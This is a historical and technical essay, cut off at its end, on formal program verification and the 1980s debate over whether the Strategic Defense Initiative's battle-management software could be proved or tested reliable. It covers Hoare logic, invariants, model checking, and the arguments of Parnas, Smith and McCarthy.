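# Formal verification of safety-critical autonomous software, from the Strategic Defense Initiative to present practice

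## Program proofs and the software of the Strategic Defense Initiative

Formal verification uses mathematical logic to prove that a program or design meets its specification, a precise written statement of what the system must and must not do. Testing, the usual way to gain confidence in software, runs the program on selected cases and compares the results with what its makers wanted. A proof reasons from the text of the program, so it can cover every case, including those nobody thought to test. Because these proofs are long and tedious, another program usually checks them.

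Engineers today use program proofs for railway signalling, aircraft and operating systems, among other things. In the 1980s the method became linked to a much more ambitious project, the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), an American research programme for a defence against nuclear missiles. The software for such a defence would have had to work without a rehearsal the first time it was needed, and remain inactive at all other times. Program proofs might have shown that it would do so if testing could not.

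### What a program proof is

In 1969 the British computer scientist Tony Hoare, in *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming*, introduced a notation that is still the easiest way into the subject. He wrote P {Q} R to mean that if the statement P is true before the program Q starts, the statement R will be true when Q finishes. P is the precondition, and R is now called the postcondition. Suppose Q is the instruction x := x + 1, which adds one to the whole number x, and the desired postcondition is x ≥ 1. The rule for assignments works backwards, replacing x with x + 1 in the postcondition to get the precondition x + 1 ≥ 1, or x ≥ 0. Another rule covers instructions run in sequence. If the postcondition of one is the precondition of the next, then whenever the first precondition is true before the two run, the last postcondition will be true when they finish.

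Many important programs never finish. A railway signal or a weapon controller responds to commands for as long as it has power, so there is no final result to describe. The useful kind of statement about such programs is an invariant, which holds at the start, is preserved by every step, and therefore, by induction, always holds.

Take a firing interlock, the piece of software that stands between a weapon and anyone who might fire it. It has three variables, *authorised*, *armed* and *fired*, each of them true or false, and all three start false. Three operations can change them:

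```
Authorise:   authorised := true
Arm:         if authorised then armed := true
Fire:        if armed then fired := true
```

The one-line specification is that *fired* implies *authorised*. In logic, "A implies B" excludes only the case where A is true and B is false, so the specification rules out only unauthorised shots.

The obvious way to prove it is to assume the line true before each operation and show that it is still true afterwards. Authorise gives no trouble, because *authorised* is true when it ends. Arm touches neither of the variables in the line. But at Fire the attempt gets stuck. Fire looks at *armed* and never at *authorised*, and nothing assumed so far connects the two. The program is right and the line is true, yet the line is too weak to carry its own induction. The cure is to prove more than one originally wanted. Add a second statement, that *armed* implies *authorised*,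 and take the two together:

- At the start everything is false, so both statements hold.
- After Authorise, *authorised* is true, so both hold whatever the other variables are.
- Arm does nothing if *authorised* is false. If *authorised* is true, then *armed* becomes true as well, and both statements hold.
- Fire does nothing if *armed* is false. If *armed* is true, the second statement guarantees that *authorised* is true already, so *fired* can become true without breaking the first.

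Every possible run of the interlock is the starting state followed by some sequence of these operations. Both statements therefore hold after any number of commands in any order, and the proof does not require listing the orders.

Suppose a maintenance engineer, to avoid requesting authority for every check of the arming circuit, removes the condition from Arm, leaving only *armed* := true. Three of the four steps above still hold. The step for Arm fails because it can begin with all three variables false, which both statements allow, and end with *armed* true and *authorised* false. The failed step shows the sequence that leads to an unauthorised shot, Arm followed by Fire. The proof fails at Arm, where the fault is, although the shot happens during Fire.

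A proof can fail because the specification is wrong. If the original interlock had a fourth operation, Cancel, which set *authorised* back to false, someone could properly authorise, arm and fire the weapon and then cancel the authority. *Fired* would then be true and *authorised* false, which violates the specification even though no one would object to what happened. The specification should have required authority to be in force at the moment of firing. Cancel also introduces a real fault, since a weapon armed before the cancellation can still fire after it. In *Program Verification*, a survey from the mid-1980s, Robert Boyer and J Strother Moore complained that when a formula turns out to be unprovable, the user has to work out whether the program or the specification is wrong. They likened this to locating an unseen body in space from its pull on its neighbours.

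Even for the sound version of the interlock, the proof establishes only that *fired* implies *authorised*, where *authorised* is a variable in the program. The proof rests on environment assumptions, which are claims about the world that it cannot establish. One is that the variable became true because a person entitled to give the order gave it. Others are that the hardware carries out each operation correctly and completes one before it begins another. The specification gap is the difference between what the proof establishes and what people want, which is that no weapon leaves without a lawful order.

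"*Fired* implies *authorised*" is a safety property, a requirement that something bad never happens. An interlock that ignored every command would satisfy it. Ruling out such an interlock requires a liveness property, a requirement that something good eventually happens, for instance that once the weapon is armed, a Fire command eventually leads to a shot. Because a weapon must respond in time, it needs a liveness property with a deadline, called a timed response property. Missile defence needs both safety and liveness properties because it can fail by false activation, going into action with no attack or no authority, or fail on demand, by not working when an attack comes.

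### Loops, provers and model checkers

Invariants are also used to reason about loops in programs that finish. Hoare's example divides x by y by repeated subtraction. It sets a remainder r to x and a quotient q to 0, then subtracts y from r and adds one to q for as long as y is no larger than r. When 17 is divided by 5, r takes the values 17, 12, 7 and 2 while q takes the values 0, 1, 2 and 3. The invariant is x = r + y × q. It holds at the start, and each pass preserves it because r falls by y and y × q rises by y. When the loop stops, y must be larger than r, and that fact together with the invariant is the definition of a quotient and remainder. The proof does not get longer as x gets larger.

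Hoare himself pointed out that P {Q} R applies only to runs that finish. If y is 0, the division program subtracts 0 from r forever and the proof is still valid, so termination has to be proved separately.

In practice machines do much of this work. The user annotates the program with a precondition, a postcondition and an invariant for each loop. For every path from one annotation to the next, a verification condition generator then produces a formula of pure logic that must be true if the program is correct. Boyer and Moore's example, a short program for factorials (the product of the numbers from 1 to n), yields three such formulas, for entering, repeating and leaving the loop. The formulas must still be proved. A theorem prover searches for the steps of a proof itself, while a proof checker only confirms that each step of a given proof is valid. The checker is simpler and easier to trust.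 According to Boyer and Moore, one way to verify the verifier was to run a prover's output through a primitive but trusted checker.

Apt and Olderog, in their history of Hoare's logic, list model checking among the alternatives to that logic. A model checker needs no invariant from the user. It starts from the initial state of a model and automatically searches every state the operations can reach for one that breaks the property. The interlock has eight conceivable states, since three variables can each take two values, but the three original operations reach only four of them, all harmless. With the altered Arm, the search would find a violation after two steps and return the sequence Arm, Fire. A concrete run like this is much more useful to an engineer than an unprovable formula. The drawback is the number of states. Each further true-or-false variable doubles the number of conceivable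 states, and a single 32-bit number multiplies it by more than four billion.

### From Turing to the first mechanical proofs

The idea of proving programs correct is nearly as old as the stored-program computer. Alan Turing presented it in June 1949, in a short talk called "Checking a large routine" at the conference that inaugurated the EDSAC computer in Cambridge. *How can we reason about software?* (Leroy, 2021) reproduces most of the talk. Turing began with the sum of five four-digit numbers. Anyone checking the total has to do the whole sum at one sitting, because of the carries. If the person who did the addition also writes down the total of each column of digits, the checker can take the columns separately and in any order. Turing wanted programmers to do the same for programs, by making assertions about the state of the machine at marked points, so that a checker could verify each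 stretch of code between two points independently of the rest. His example computed factorials using only addition, in two nested loops. To show that the program terminates, he asked the programmer to supply a quantity that keeps decreasing and vanishes when the machine stops. Filliâtre, in *Proof from Turing's Checking a Large Routine (1949)*, has written out the routine for Why3, a modern proof tool, with its precondition, invariants and decreasing quantities as lines that a machine can check.

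Boyer and Moore trace the same method to the reports on programming that Herman Goldstine and John von Neumann wrote in the 1940s. John McCarthy, a founder of artificial intelligence, promoted it next, proposing around 1960 that programmers debug proofs instead of programs. McCarthy (1989) later wrote in *The Very Idea of Program Verification* that the aim was to eliminate testing on cases by having the user correct a proof until a computer accepted it. He assumed from the beginning that a machine would have to check the proofs.

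In 1967 Robert Floyd generalized Turing's technique by attaching assertions of any kind to the arrows of a flowchart. Hoare, who acknowledged his debt to Floyd, applied the method to the text of programs and turned it into a small set of axioms and rules. The combination is called the Floyd-Hoare method. Hoare's first version left out much, including arrays, subroutines and parallel execution, and he warned that proofs of serious programs would not become common until far more powerful techniques existed. He thought such proofs were worth having because the consequences of a software error could range from a lost spacecraft to a world war.

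In 1969 James King, a student of Floyd's, produced the first program to carry out such proofs mechanically. By the mid-1980s two systems had gone well beyond textbook examples. Researchers at Stanford had verified a compiler for the programming language Pascal, about 3,000 lines of code. At the University of Texas at Austin, Don Good's group had used its own language, Gypsy, to verify the software connecting a machine to a computer network. That program had over 4,200 lines and required some 2,600 mechanically proved verification conditions, and Boyer and Moore called it the largest program anyone had verified by machine. They also listed real-time control among the areas the field had virtually ignored, where they could report only a small study of their own. It proved that a short steering program would keep a vehicle on its path as the crosswind changed. Much of the difficulty lay in specifying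 the physical world that such a program has to deal with, which a proof of missile-defence software would also require.

### What SDI asked of software

On 23 March 1983 President Ronald Reagan called on American scientists to find the means of making nuclear missiles "impotent and obsolete". According to the published *Summary and Conclusions of the Defensive Technologies Study*, he ordered a study shortly afterwards of whether this was technically possible, and James Fletcher led the team. A new Pentagon office, the Strategic Defense Initiative Organization, then took charge of the research. Its task for the 1980s was to provide the knowledge needed to decide, in the early 1990s, whether to build any defenses.

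Battle management software would be central to any such system. In *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems*, the software engineer David Parnas (1985) set out what Reagan's request required of this software. It would have to warn of an attack quickly and reliably, and work out where the attack came from and what it was aimed at. It would have to calculate each missile's path, tell warheads from decoys, and coordinate the interception through every phase of flight, deciding which sensor or weapon was responsible for which target. It would also have to control each weapon in detail and judge whether each attempt to destroy a target had succeeded.

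The time available for all this depends on the flight of a ballistic missile. The figures below come from the Eastport Study Group's *Summer Study 1985* (1985). The Strategic Defense Initiative Organization had asked the group, a panel from industry, government and universities, to examine the computing problem.

| Phase of flight | Time available | What the defence has to hit |
|---|---|---|
| Boost | Several minutes | A large, fragile missile, easy to see by its exhaust |
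| Midcourse | 20 to 30 minutes for an intercontinental missile | About ten warheads from each missile, travelling among decoys |
| Terminal | As little as 40 seconds | Warheads re-entering the atmosphere, where light decoys fall behind |

For submarine-launched missiles, the midcourse phase might be extremely brief or absent. Boost is the best phase in which to attack, because one hit then destroys every warhead and decoy the missile carries, but most of the defence's weapons would be out of range. Weapons able to reach a missile while its engines burn would have to be in orbit, and the panel assumed that each could strike at a range of about 2,000 kilometres, which covers some 2.5 per cent of the Earth's surface. If all the missiles rose from one spot, only 2.5 per cent of the orbiting weapons could fire at them during boost. Even a launch area of 1,000 by 2,000 kilometres would raise the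 share to only about 10 per cent. Much of the interception would therefore have to happen in midcourse, after the missiles had released their decoys and the number of objects had multiplied.

The software would be spread over many satellites and ground stations, and it would have to keep up with the battle. In the Eastport Study Group's sketch, a small group of satellites above a launch area might update its shared picture of the missiles every ten milliseconds or so, while commanders would receive a summary of the whole battle about once a second. The membership of these groups would change continually as the satellites moved along their orbits. The software would include interlocks like the one above, since the panel wanted the release of weapons to remain under human authority, but they would be a tiny part of the whole.

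Nobody knew how large the complete software would be. In its volume on battle management, the Fletcher team estimated 6 to 10 million instructions, a figure that McCarthy (1985) cited in a letter defending the project. The team also concluded that the software would be far more complex and difficult than anything yet achieved, civil or military. By the end of 1985, the phrase "10 million lines of error-free code" was familiar enough for the Eastport Study Group to call it celebrated. A program of 10 million lines is considerably larger than one of 10 million instructions, because one line of a modern programming language can become many machine instructions.

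Later estimates still varied widely. *SDI* (1988), a study Congress commissioned from its Office of Technology Assessment, quoted a range of 2 to 30 times the size of the largest existing systems. Barry Boehm, who had devised the most popular method of estimating software costs, told the office that estimates he knew of could easily be wrong by a factor of three. The larger military systems of the day had up to 3 million lines of code, so if those are the right comparison, the range is 6 million to 90 million lines. The combat software of the Navy's Aegis ships had about 2 million instructions, so the Fletcher figure is three to five times that size. The width of the range mainly reflects the fact that no one had yet decided what the software was to do.

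Programs become too large to test exhaustively long before they reach millions of lines. The Office of Technology Assessment cited the computer scientist John Shore's calculation that trying every possible sum on an eight-digit pocket calculator, at one per second, would take about 1.3 billion years. Developers of large systems therefore test a few scenarios, made as realistic as they can manage, and rely on actual use to expose the remaining faults. The engineers of Safeguard, an earlier American missile defence, installed a test version on a Pacific island and fired one or two missiles at it at a time. SDI had to meet an attack involving thousands of warheads, nearby nuclear explosions and an enemy trying to destroy the defence itself, which no one could stage as a test. Its first real use would be in a nuclear war, and the Office of Technology Assessment observed that this would probably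 also be its last.

Governments believe that their nuclear offensives would work, although nobody can stage a full one as a test. The Eastport Study Group explained why the same reasoning does not extend to a defence that depends on close coordination. If one type of offensive missile has hit its target in 16 of 20 test flights, planners can expect roughly that proportion in a war, because the failure of one missile does not generally cause the failure of the next. The parts of a closely coordinated defence lack this independence, since they share data and divide up the targets among themselves. A program that runs perfectly under a light load can collapse under a heavy one, when delays and faults combine in ways that no one foresaw. Good results from small tests would therefore be rather weak evidence of how the defence would perform in a full attack.

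Proof was attractive because it requires no missiles and no enemy, and a proved invariant holds after any number of commands, in any order. Hoare had written in 1969 that once people had established the correctness of a program, its compiler and its hardware with mathematical certainty, only the reliability of the electronics would limit their confidence in the results. No other technique offered even the prospect of such confidence for a system that would get one chance. The Eastport Study Group named two small, critical pieces of the software as candidates for proof: the code that releases weapons and the code that keeps communications secure. By the Fletcher team's estimate, the rest of the software would be hundreds of times longer than the largest program yet proved, which had 4,200 lines, and perhaps two thousand times longer, depending on how many instructions are counted per line.

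## The dispute over proof and testing, 1985 to 1989

Parnas had sat on the panel that became the Eastport Study Group. He resigned on 28 June 1985 and submitted with his letter eight short essays arguing that nobody would ever be able to trust the software. He did not object to military work as such, having spent more than eight years on real-time software for military aircraft. Since 1977 he had also been rebuilding a Navy program by the methods academics recommend, including a formal specification for every part. That project should have taken two to four years but was still going on when he resigned.

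In one of the essays, Parnas argued that program proofs could not make the SDI software reliable. He listed his reasons without sorting them. Some concerned the provers and proof methods of 1985, which were likely to improve. Others concerned specification and would hold even if a machine could prove every true statement.

### The state of proof in 1985

Parnas first noted that the programs whose proofs he had seen were all well under 500 lines long. They performed neatly defined mathematical tasks and avoided side effects (changes a routine makes to data outside itself), which practical programs depend on. He had never seen a proof of anything like a model of the Earth's gravity field, an ordinary component of military software. Mechanical provers did not help much, because the programs they could handle were several orders of magnitude smaller than the battle management software.

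The Texas group's proof of a 4,200-line program shows that larger programs had been verified than his experience suggested. It does little to show that SDI's software could be verified, since that software would have been hundreds or thousands of times larger. But the limit on size can rise as machines and tools improve, so the argument from size supports a conclusion only about 1985 and perhaps the decade after it.

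Parnas also questioned whether anyone should believe a long proof. Even mathematicians publish faulty proofs. Proofs tend to be reliable when they are short, polished and carefully read, and Parnas expected a proof of any portion of the SDI software to be long, complex and read only by its author. Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis had already argued in a much-disputed 1979 paper, *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, that mathematicians come to believe a theorem because colleagues read the proof, look for holes in it, simplify it and use the result in their own work. They thought nobody would do this for a mass of tedious formulas about a single program, so a program proof could never earn the same belief. Lipton later sat on the Eastport panel.

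A proof checker removes much of this objection, because it applies the same rules to the last line of a long proof as to the first. The checker itself may be wrong, but as McCarthy later pointed out, one checker serves for many proofs, so it can be worth a great deal of human scrutiny. It cannot judge whether the statement proved was the right one, so people still have to read the specification. If that is also enormous and tedious, the objection De Millo, Lipton and Perlis raised applies to it too.

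Concurrency was another difficulty, because a defence spread over many satellites had to do many things at once. The most practical proof methods applied to programs that take one step after another. If two processes each add one to a shared count of missiles, both can read 5 and then write 6, leaving the count one too low. This can happen even though Hoare's rule for x := x + 1 is sound for either process alone. A proof has to allow for every order in which the steps can interleave, and two processes of only ten steps each can interleave in 184,756 ways. Parnas acknowledged recent progress with processes that communicate only by messages. Shared memory was harder, though better methods might reduce this difficulty too.

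Parnas ended with the problem of damage. The defence would have to work with part of its equipment destroyed, and in twenty years he had seen one attempt to prove that a program would get the right answer despite a hardware failure. He wrote that this proof made extremely unrealistic assumptions. The difficulty involves both the technology of proof and the specification. Given a list of the failures to expect, engineers can try to prove that a design survives them, as researchers were doing for SIFT, a fault-tolerant aircraft computer. But Parnas was talking about unknown failures. A proof that three processors can outvote a faulty one assumes that only one is faulty, and an enemy attack on the satellites could disable more than one.

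### What a better prover would not change

Parnas gave specification only one short paragraph, but it contains the essay's strongest argument. No specification for the SDI software existed, so there was nothing to prove the program against. Even if someone wrote one, a specification gap would remain, because the specification itself might be wrong or incomplete, and nobody could prove that a program satisfying it would do what people expected.

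The gap exists for every program, even those that people rightly trust. His other essays explain why it would be so wide for SDI. People generally learn what to specify by using a similar system, and nobody had used a system like SDI. Fire-control software also depends on assumptions about its targets, which determine how it recognises them, how often it samples its sensors and how it filters out noise. The enemy controls the targets' characteristics and can change some of them on the day of battle.

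A specification might define a warhead as any falling object that cools slowly, because all the decoys known to the designers cool quickly. A machine could then check a proof that the program fires at every such object and at nothing else. If the enemy puts small heaters in the decoys, the proof is still valid, but the defence wastes ammunition on them. A faster prover would not prevent this, because the error is in the specification.

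Brian Cantwell Smith (1985), a computer scientist at Xerox, made a more general version of the argument in *The Limits of Correctness*, a paper for a symposium on accidental nuclear war that opened in Budapest on the day Parnas resigned. Smith observed that designers first form a simplified model of the world and then write both the program and the specification in terms of that model. A proof compares the program with the specification but not the model with the world, and Smith held that there was no theory of how to make the second comparison. He wanted computer scientists to call what a proof establishes "relative consistency", and thought that calling it correctness was somewhere between misleading and immoral.

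Smith's simplest example is a program that takes a number C and must find A and B such that A × B = C. Someone writes the program, proves it correct, and tries it on 14, hoping for 2 and 7. It returns 1 and 14. The proof is sound, but the programmer forgot to exclude 1. Once that is fixed, the program might return −1 and −14. Anyone can see that these answers are unwanted and try again. The designers of the early-warning radar at Thule in Greenland discovered their own omission in October 1960, when it reported the rising moon as a large Soviet attack. Smith argued that a proof would probably not have helped them, because a specification based on the same model would also have left out the moon.

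Smith saw some value in proofs, because trying to construct one forces people to state their model explicitly and exposes many ordinary mistakes. Frederick Brooks, well known for his writing on large software projects, accepted the same limit on proof without opposing SDI. He told a Senate subcommittee that he saw no reason why engineers could not build what SDI required with existing software methods. But he also wrote in 1987 that even a perfect proof establishes only that a program meets its specification, and that arriving at a complete and consistent specification is the hardest part of the task.

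### McCarthy's reply

McCarthy, who had been promoting program proofs for some 25 years, thought the critics were claiming more than their science could support. His replies from the summer of 1985 survive as drafts. In *Computing for SDI* (McCarthy, 1985), a rough, partly edited file dated 28 July, he wrote that no law of computer science prevents the verification of even the most complex programs. *Statement on SDI* (McCarthy, 1985), dated 7 August, answers a report in *Science* on Parnas's resignation. The report had quoted another computer scientist, Anthony Ralston, as seeing no prospect of anyone writing 10 million correct lines of code. McCarthy replied that no principle rules out 10 million correct lines, or 100 million.

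He was right that no such law exists. The nearest thing to one is Turing's proof that no single procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether it will finish. Turing's result does not prevent people from proving a particular program correct, especially one written to be verified. But the absence of a law offers limited comfort. The Eastport Study Group also noted that no formula could predict whether a large software project would succeed, and concluded that the government should avoid relying on a difficult one.

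McCarthy's point also leaves much of Parnas's case intact. Parnas did say that such systems could not be built, but he mainly argued that even if the engineers got all ten million lines right, nobody would have good reason to believe they had.

McCarthy proposed simulation and proof as ways to provide that confidence without a battle. In a letter dated 31 July, with the addressee's name still blank, he wrote that engineers could simulate conditions more demanding than a real attack, prove parts of the program correct and have a computer check the proofs. His notes of 28 July combine the two methods. If the simulated environment is itself a program, one can reason about the defence and the environment running together. Such a proof could cover every attack the simulated environment can produce, while a simulation run covers only one.

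That would be a real advance on testing, but it would not close the specification gap. Smith pointed out that simulations use the designers' model, so they cannot test whether the model fits the world. If nobody has thought of heated decoys, they will be missing from both the simulated attacks and the theorem. In his notes, McCarthy requires programs to adapt to uncertainty about the environment and the enemy's weapons, but someone must still specify how much uncertainty, and of what kind.

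McCarthy also argued from the missing specification. Since nobody had chosen the sensors or weapons, he argued, nobody could know what the software required, and the critics had no basis for calling it impossible. This is a fair objection to confident estimates of the software's size, but a much weaker one to the argument about the enemy, who could still change the decoys after the designers had settled everything else.

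He also argued that a defence does not have to be perfect to deter, because an attacker who expects to lose an unknown share of the warheads may decide not to launch them. The two sides were partly judging different projects. According to Adams's 1990 master's thesis, *A Framework for Understanding the Strategic Defense Initiatives' Software Debates*, Parnas held that only eliminating both sides' arsenals would make nuclear weapons impotent and obsolete. Danny Cohen, who chaired the Eastport panel, would have counted any progress towards missile defence as a major accomplishment.

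If the goal is deterrence, McCarthy's argument is a good reason to accept a defence that lets some warheads through, but it does not justify accepting false activation, which has no deterrent effect. A country that has come to rely on its defence system may also be worse off when a major flaw appears than if it had never built the system, which is how Parnas described catastrophic failure.

In his *Statement on SDI* of December 1985, again a draft, McCarthy wrote that hardware had caused far more failures in the space programme than software had, and that SDI could therefore afford to spend much more on software than earlier projects had found necessary. He admitted that the comparison with hardware was an impression from reading the newspapers, and proposed a survey of how many failures, delays and cost overruns were due to programs. In a letter to Stanford's student newspaper, McCarthy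 (1987) wrote that he still knew of no such study, and that if the programs were well tested, the remaining bugs were unlikely to appear in a single attack.

Parnas had explained why the reliability of other military software might not carry over to missile defense. Military software becomes reliable partly because people repair it in the field. Programmers travelled by helicopter to Navy ships, and in Vietnam they left debugging notes on the walls of the trucks that carried the computers. A missile attack would leave no time for such repairs.

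### The telephone network as a test case

McCarthy's favourite precedent was the software AT&T had introduced for electronic telephone switching. In his notes of 28 July, he described it as about the same length as the projected SDI program, which would mean some 10 million instructions. According to the letter of 31 July, it had 50 million lines and 14,000 interconnections, compared with an estimated 4,500 interconnections for SDI. In both accounts, the program worked when AT&T turned it on, although nobody had tested it from end to end.

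People who designed and maintained AT&T's switching systems gave a different account in a letter to Congress. They wrote that new equipment rarely performed reliably when it first joined the network, despite rigorous tests, and that the software had about one error per thousand lines at that stage. At that rate, 50 million lines would contain 50,000 errors. The figure partly supports McCarthy's position, since it suggests that a system can contain many errors and still connect most calls.

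The Office of Technology Assessment compared SDI with the telephone network in its 1988 study for Congress. The network had a long history of heavy use, a predictable environment, stable requirements and well-understood predecessors. Failures did little harm, because a caller could dial again and engineers could put the old exchange back if a new one malfunctioned. SDI would have none of these advantages. The telephone system also had a simple design and a disciplined development process, but nobody could judge SDI on either because it had no design yet.

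On 15 January 1990 AT&T's long-distance network failed for about nine hours, and tens of millions of calls did not go through. The company had installed new software in its 114 long-distance switching centres the month before. One centre detected a minor fault, took itself out of service for a few seconds and came back, as designed. The neighbouring centres then had to record its return. Because of one misplaced instruction, if a second message reached a centre within about a hundredth of a second, while it was still updating its records, the centre damaged its own data and had to reset too. Its return could then trigger the same failure in its neighbours, and the resets spread through the whole network.

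The failure is compatible with McCarthy's claim about how the network first performed, but it shows that a good start proves little. The faulty software had passed its tests and carried traffic for a month before the right two messages arrived close enough together to trigger the bug. The failure is also hard to reconcile with his hope that remaining bugs would not appear during a single attack, because an attack would make equipment fail and recover in rapid succession, which is the situation that exposed this bug. But the episode rather favours his case for proof. An attempt to prove that every sequence of messages leaves a centre's records intact could have failed at the misplaced instruction, and it would not have required a model of an enemy.

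### Changing the system to suit the tests

The Eastport Study Group reported in December 1985, six months after Parnas left it. It concluded that the software could be built with technology that could exist within several years. This gave McCarthy's position only qualified support, because the conclusion did not extend to the designs the panel had reviewed. The several contractors who produced them had arranged the sensors and weapons first and treated the software as something to add later, at less than 5 per cent of the total cost. The panel considered these designs infeasible because they required excessively sophisticated software that nobody could test adequately. Parnas and his former colleagues therefore largely agreed about the system as the contractors then imagined it.

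The panel expected no breakthrough in programming methods and did not think proof would be sufficient by itself. Even for the weapons-release code, which it considered a good candidate for proof, it thought a simple design mattered more. Its main proposal was to simplify what the software had to do. The contractors had followed an idealised model in which every weapon and sensor shared information about every object in the sky. The panel instead wanted small battle groups that could fight on their own, under a common command that kept control of weapons release.

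This would waste some ammunition, since two groups may shoot at the same missile while another missile escapes. In the panel's preliminary simulations, weapon platforms that chose their targets independently during the boost phase needed only about 20 per cent more shots than a perfectly coordinated defence. In return, engineers could test one group at a time. If each group worked independently, the whole defence should work too.

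That inference depends on the groups being independent. Suppose a defence has 100 groups, and tests show that a typical group works nine times out of ten. If the groups fail independently, about 90 of them will work in a battle, and the chance of losing even half is negligible. But if they all share a flaw that disables them in one battle out of ten, there is a one in ten chance that every group fails, and otherwise they all work. Tests of a single group would give the same result in both cases.

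AT&T's switching centres also made many decisions locally, but in January 1990 brief status messages were enough to spread the failure because the centres all ran the same faulty software. The panel had anticipated part of this problem. It wanted different suppliers to build the groups with different hardware and software, so that a mistake in one would be unlikely to recur in the others. It also called for research into whether separate programming teams tend to make the same mistakes, which would undermine the benefit. Even fully independent teams would repeat an error if they all received the same wrong description of a Soviet decoy.

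The panel admitted that some coordination would have to remain. Sensors that observe the same missile from different angles must combine their measurements. In midcourse, the defence should direct its fire so that too many warheads do not converge on one area, which requires information from a wide region. The panel considered this coordination valuable but conceded that it would be difficult to test directly, leaving engineers to rely on simulation even though much of the interception would have to take place in midcourse.

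The Office of Technology Assessment had further doubts, noting that the analysis behind the 20 per cent figure was not available. A group that receives no tracking data from its neighbours must track more objects itself and perhaps tell warheads from decoys without help, which makes its software more complicated. Groups that exchange even a little data need nearly the same communication procedures as groups that exchange a lot. The panel's approach was still the most practical of the three, in that it reduced what had to be proved or tested, but the size of the reduction would depend on a design that did not exist.

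Errors would remain, and the panel wanted the software to tolerate them. One suggestion was to attach a margin of error to important numbers. A report of 600 missile launches, give or take 400, would indicate that the sensors disagreed and the warning was doubtful. A report of 600, give or take 4, would require several independent assessments to agree, and would be a much better reason to activate the defence.

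### The assessment for Congress

In its 1988 study, the Office of Technology Assessment treated correctness (satisfying the specification) as only one aspect of dependable software. It was more concerned with trustworthiness, or confidence that the probability of a catastrophic flaw is acceptably low. It defined catastrophic failure as a fall to 10 per cent or less of expected performance, such as a defence designed to destroy 10,000 warheads stopping only 1,000.

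The office reported some progress with program proofs but judged that, after some 20 years of work, they were still inadequate for large, complex programs. It saw no sign of ideas that would change this quickly. The Strategic Defense Initiative Organization was funding little work on verification. Of the $276 million it had spent or planned to commit to battle management by June 1987, about $4.6 million was for software verification, compared with $78 million for simulation.

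Repeated failures in simulated battles would show that the software was undependable, but nobody could measure how much confidence success would justify. Engineers usually validate a simulator by comparing its predictions with real events, but here those events would be nuclear explosions and secret enemy countermeasures. The office remarked that nobody would license a pilot who had trained only in a flight simulator.

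It concluded that no amount of peacetime testing could guarantee against a catastrophic failure, and that a software error had a significant probability of causing one in the system's first battle. The office did not quantify that probability. It based its judgement on experience with other large systems that had unique requirements and technology untested in battle, and accepted that any estimate of the software's dependability would be subjective. It also saw a risk that the software might never pass its peacetime tests, because each new Soviet countermeasure would force changes that could introduce new errors.

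The office allowed for McCarthy's argument about deterrence. A government might decide to trust software that had passed every available peacetime test, reasoning that strategic forces exist mainly to deter and that such a defence would be adequate to do so. If deterrence succeeded, the defence would never be used, and nobody would learn whether it worked. This argument offers a political reason to accept the risk but no additional evidence that the software is sound.

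### Programs, machines and landing aircraft

In *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988), the philosopher James Fetzer reopened the general question of whether proof can guarantee how a program will perform. He argued that it cannot, because logic can establish facts about an abstract algorithm, but a running program is a physical process, and we can learn what a machine will do only from experience and never with certainty.

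McCarthy's unfinished draft of September 1989, *The Very Idea of Program Verification*, is a reply to Fetzer and to De Millo, Lipton and Perlis. McCarthy granted that the computer may fail, that its manual may misdescribe it, and that the compiler, the proof checker or the specification may be faulty. But he wrote that if machine faults were the usual reason programs go wrong, everyone would be much better off. This seems the right response. Fetzer had shown that a proof leaves some risk, but so does every engineering calculation. The useful question is how much risk a proof removes. On that question, McCarthy accused both papers of relying on general philosophical and sociological considerations without examining in detail the work they criticised. He compared Fetzer's article to an imaginary one dismissing aeroplanes as toys because, 30 years after the Wright brothers, they still cannot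 cross the Atlantic.

The draft also contains McCarthy's best answer to the specification gap. He imagined a program that does part of an airport control tower's work. It receives requests to land, puts the aircraft in order, and clears each one after the previous one has left the runway. He wanted two specifications for it, and borrowed their names from the philosophy of language, which distinguishes giving a command from getting someone to obey. The *illocutionary* specification relates the program's inputs to its outputs and internal records. Whether the program meets it is a purely mathematical question. The *perlocutionary* specification is that the aircraft land safely.

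To get from the program's illocutionary specification to safe landings, McCarthy had to assume that the sensors locate the aircraft correctly, that messages arrive, that pilots obey, that the aircraft function properly, and that no one flies through the airspace without using the system. If people can state such assumptions as a mathematical theory, they may be able to prove that the aircraft land safely whenever the theory is true and the program meets its specification. The proof then applies to real aircraft to the extent that the theory is accurate. McCarthy regarded this as ordinary applied mathematics, with the same philosophical problems as any other branch.

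This answers much of Smith's complaint that proofs ignore the relation between model and world. McCarthy's method cannot prove that the assumptions are true, but it puts them in writing, where people who know about radar and pilots can examine them. An airport can enforce some of them, and pilots have every reason to cooperate. The corresponding theory for SDI would need assumptions about how Soviet warheads and decoys behave, how many satellites survive and which communication links still work, and an enemy planning an attack would have a strong incentive to make them false.

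## Activation without warning and activation by mistake

For a missile defence, the perlocutionary specification, in McCarthy's sense, has two parts. The timed response property is that the defence answers every real attack within some number of seconds, T. The safety property is that no weapon fires unless an attack is under way and a person entitled to order firing has done so. If t and u are moments in time, the two properties are:

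```
Response:  for every t, if AttackBegins(t), then Fires(u)
           for some u between t and t + T
Safety:    for every t, if Fires(t), then Attack(t) and Authority(t)
```

Like the interlock that ignored every command, a defence that never fires satisfies the safety property, while one that fires all the time satisfies the response property. No program can satisfy both if an attack begins and nobody gives the order within T seconds. A proof of both therefore needs the environment assumption that, in every real attack, someone with authority will give the order early enough for the machines to act on it.

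Both properties also refer to an attack, but no variable in the program has that meaning. At best the program computes a variable, say *alarm*, from sensor data. A prover might establish that the program fires within a few seconds once *alarm* and *authorised* are both true, and never fires otherwise. Deriving the two properties from this result requires assuming that every attack quickly makes *alarm* true and that nothing else ever does. Designers can make one of these assumptions safer by making the other riskier. If the program raises the alarm at 30 hot spots instead of three, it will produce fewer false alarms but ignore an attack by 20 missiles, and the proof holds for either threshold.

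### Working the first time

SDI's weapons would have sat idle for years and then had to work at once. Parnas pointed out that nobody could know in advance which parts would be missing. If a constellation of 100 satellites loses ten, there are about 17 trillion possible sets of survivors. A proof can cover them all with one statement, for example that the defence fires in time at any missile within range of two working satellites that can still communicate. Testers can try only a few of the sets, and they need realistic attacks to do it.

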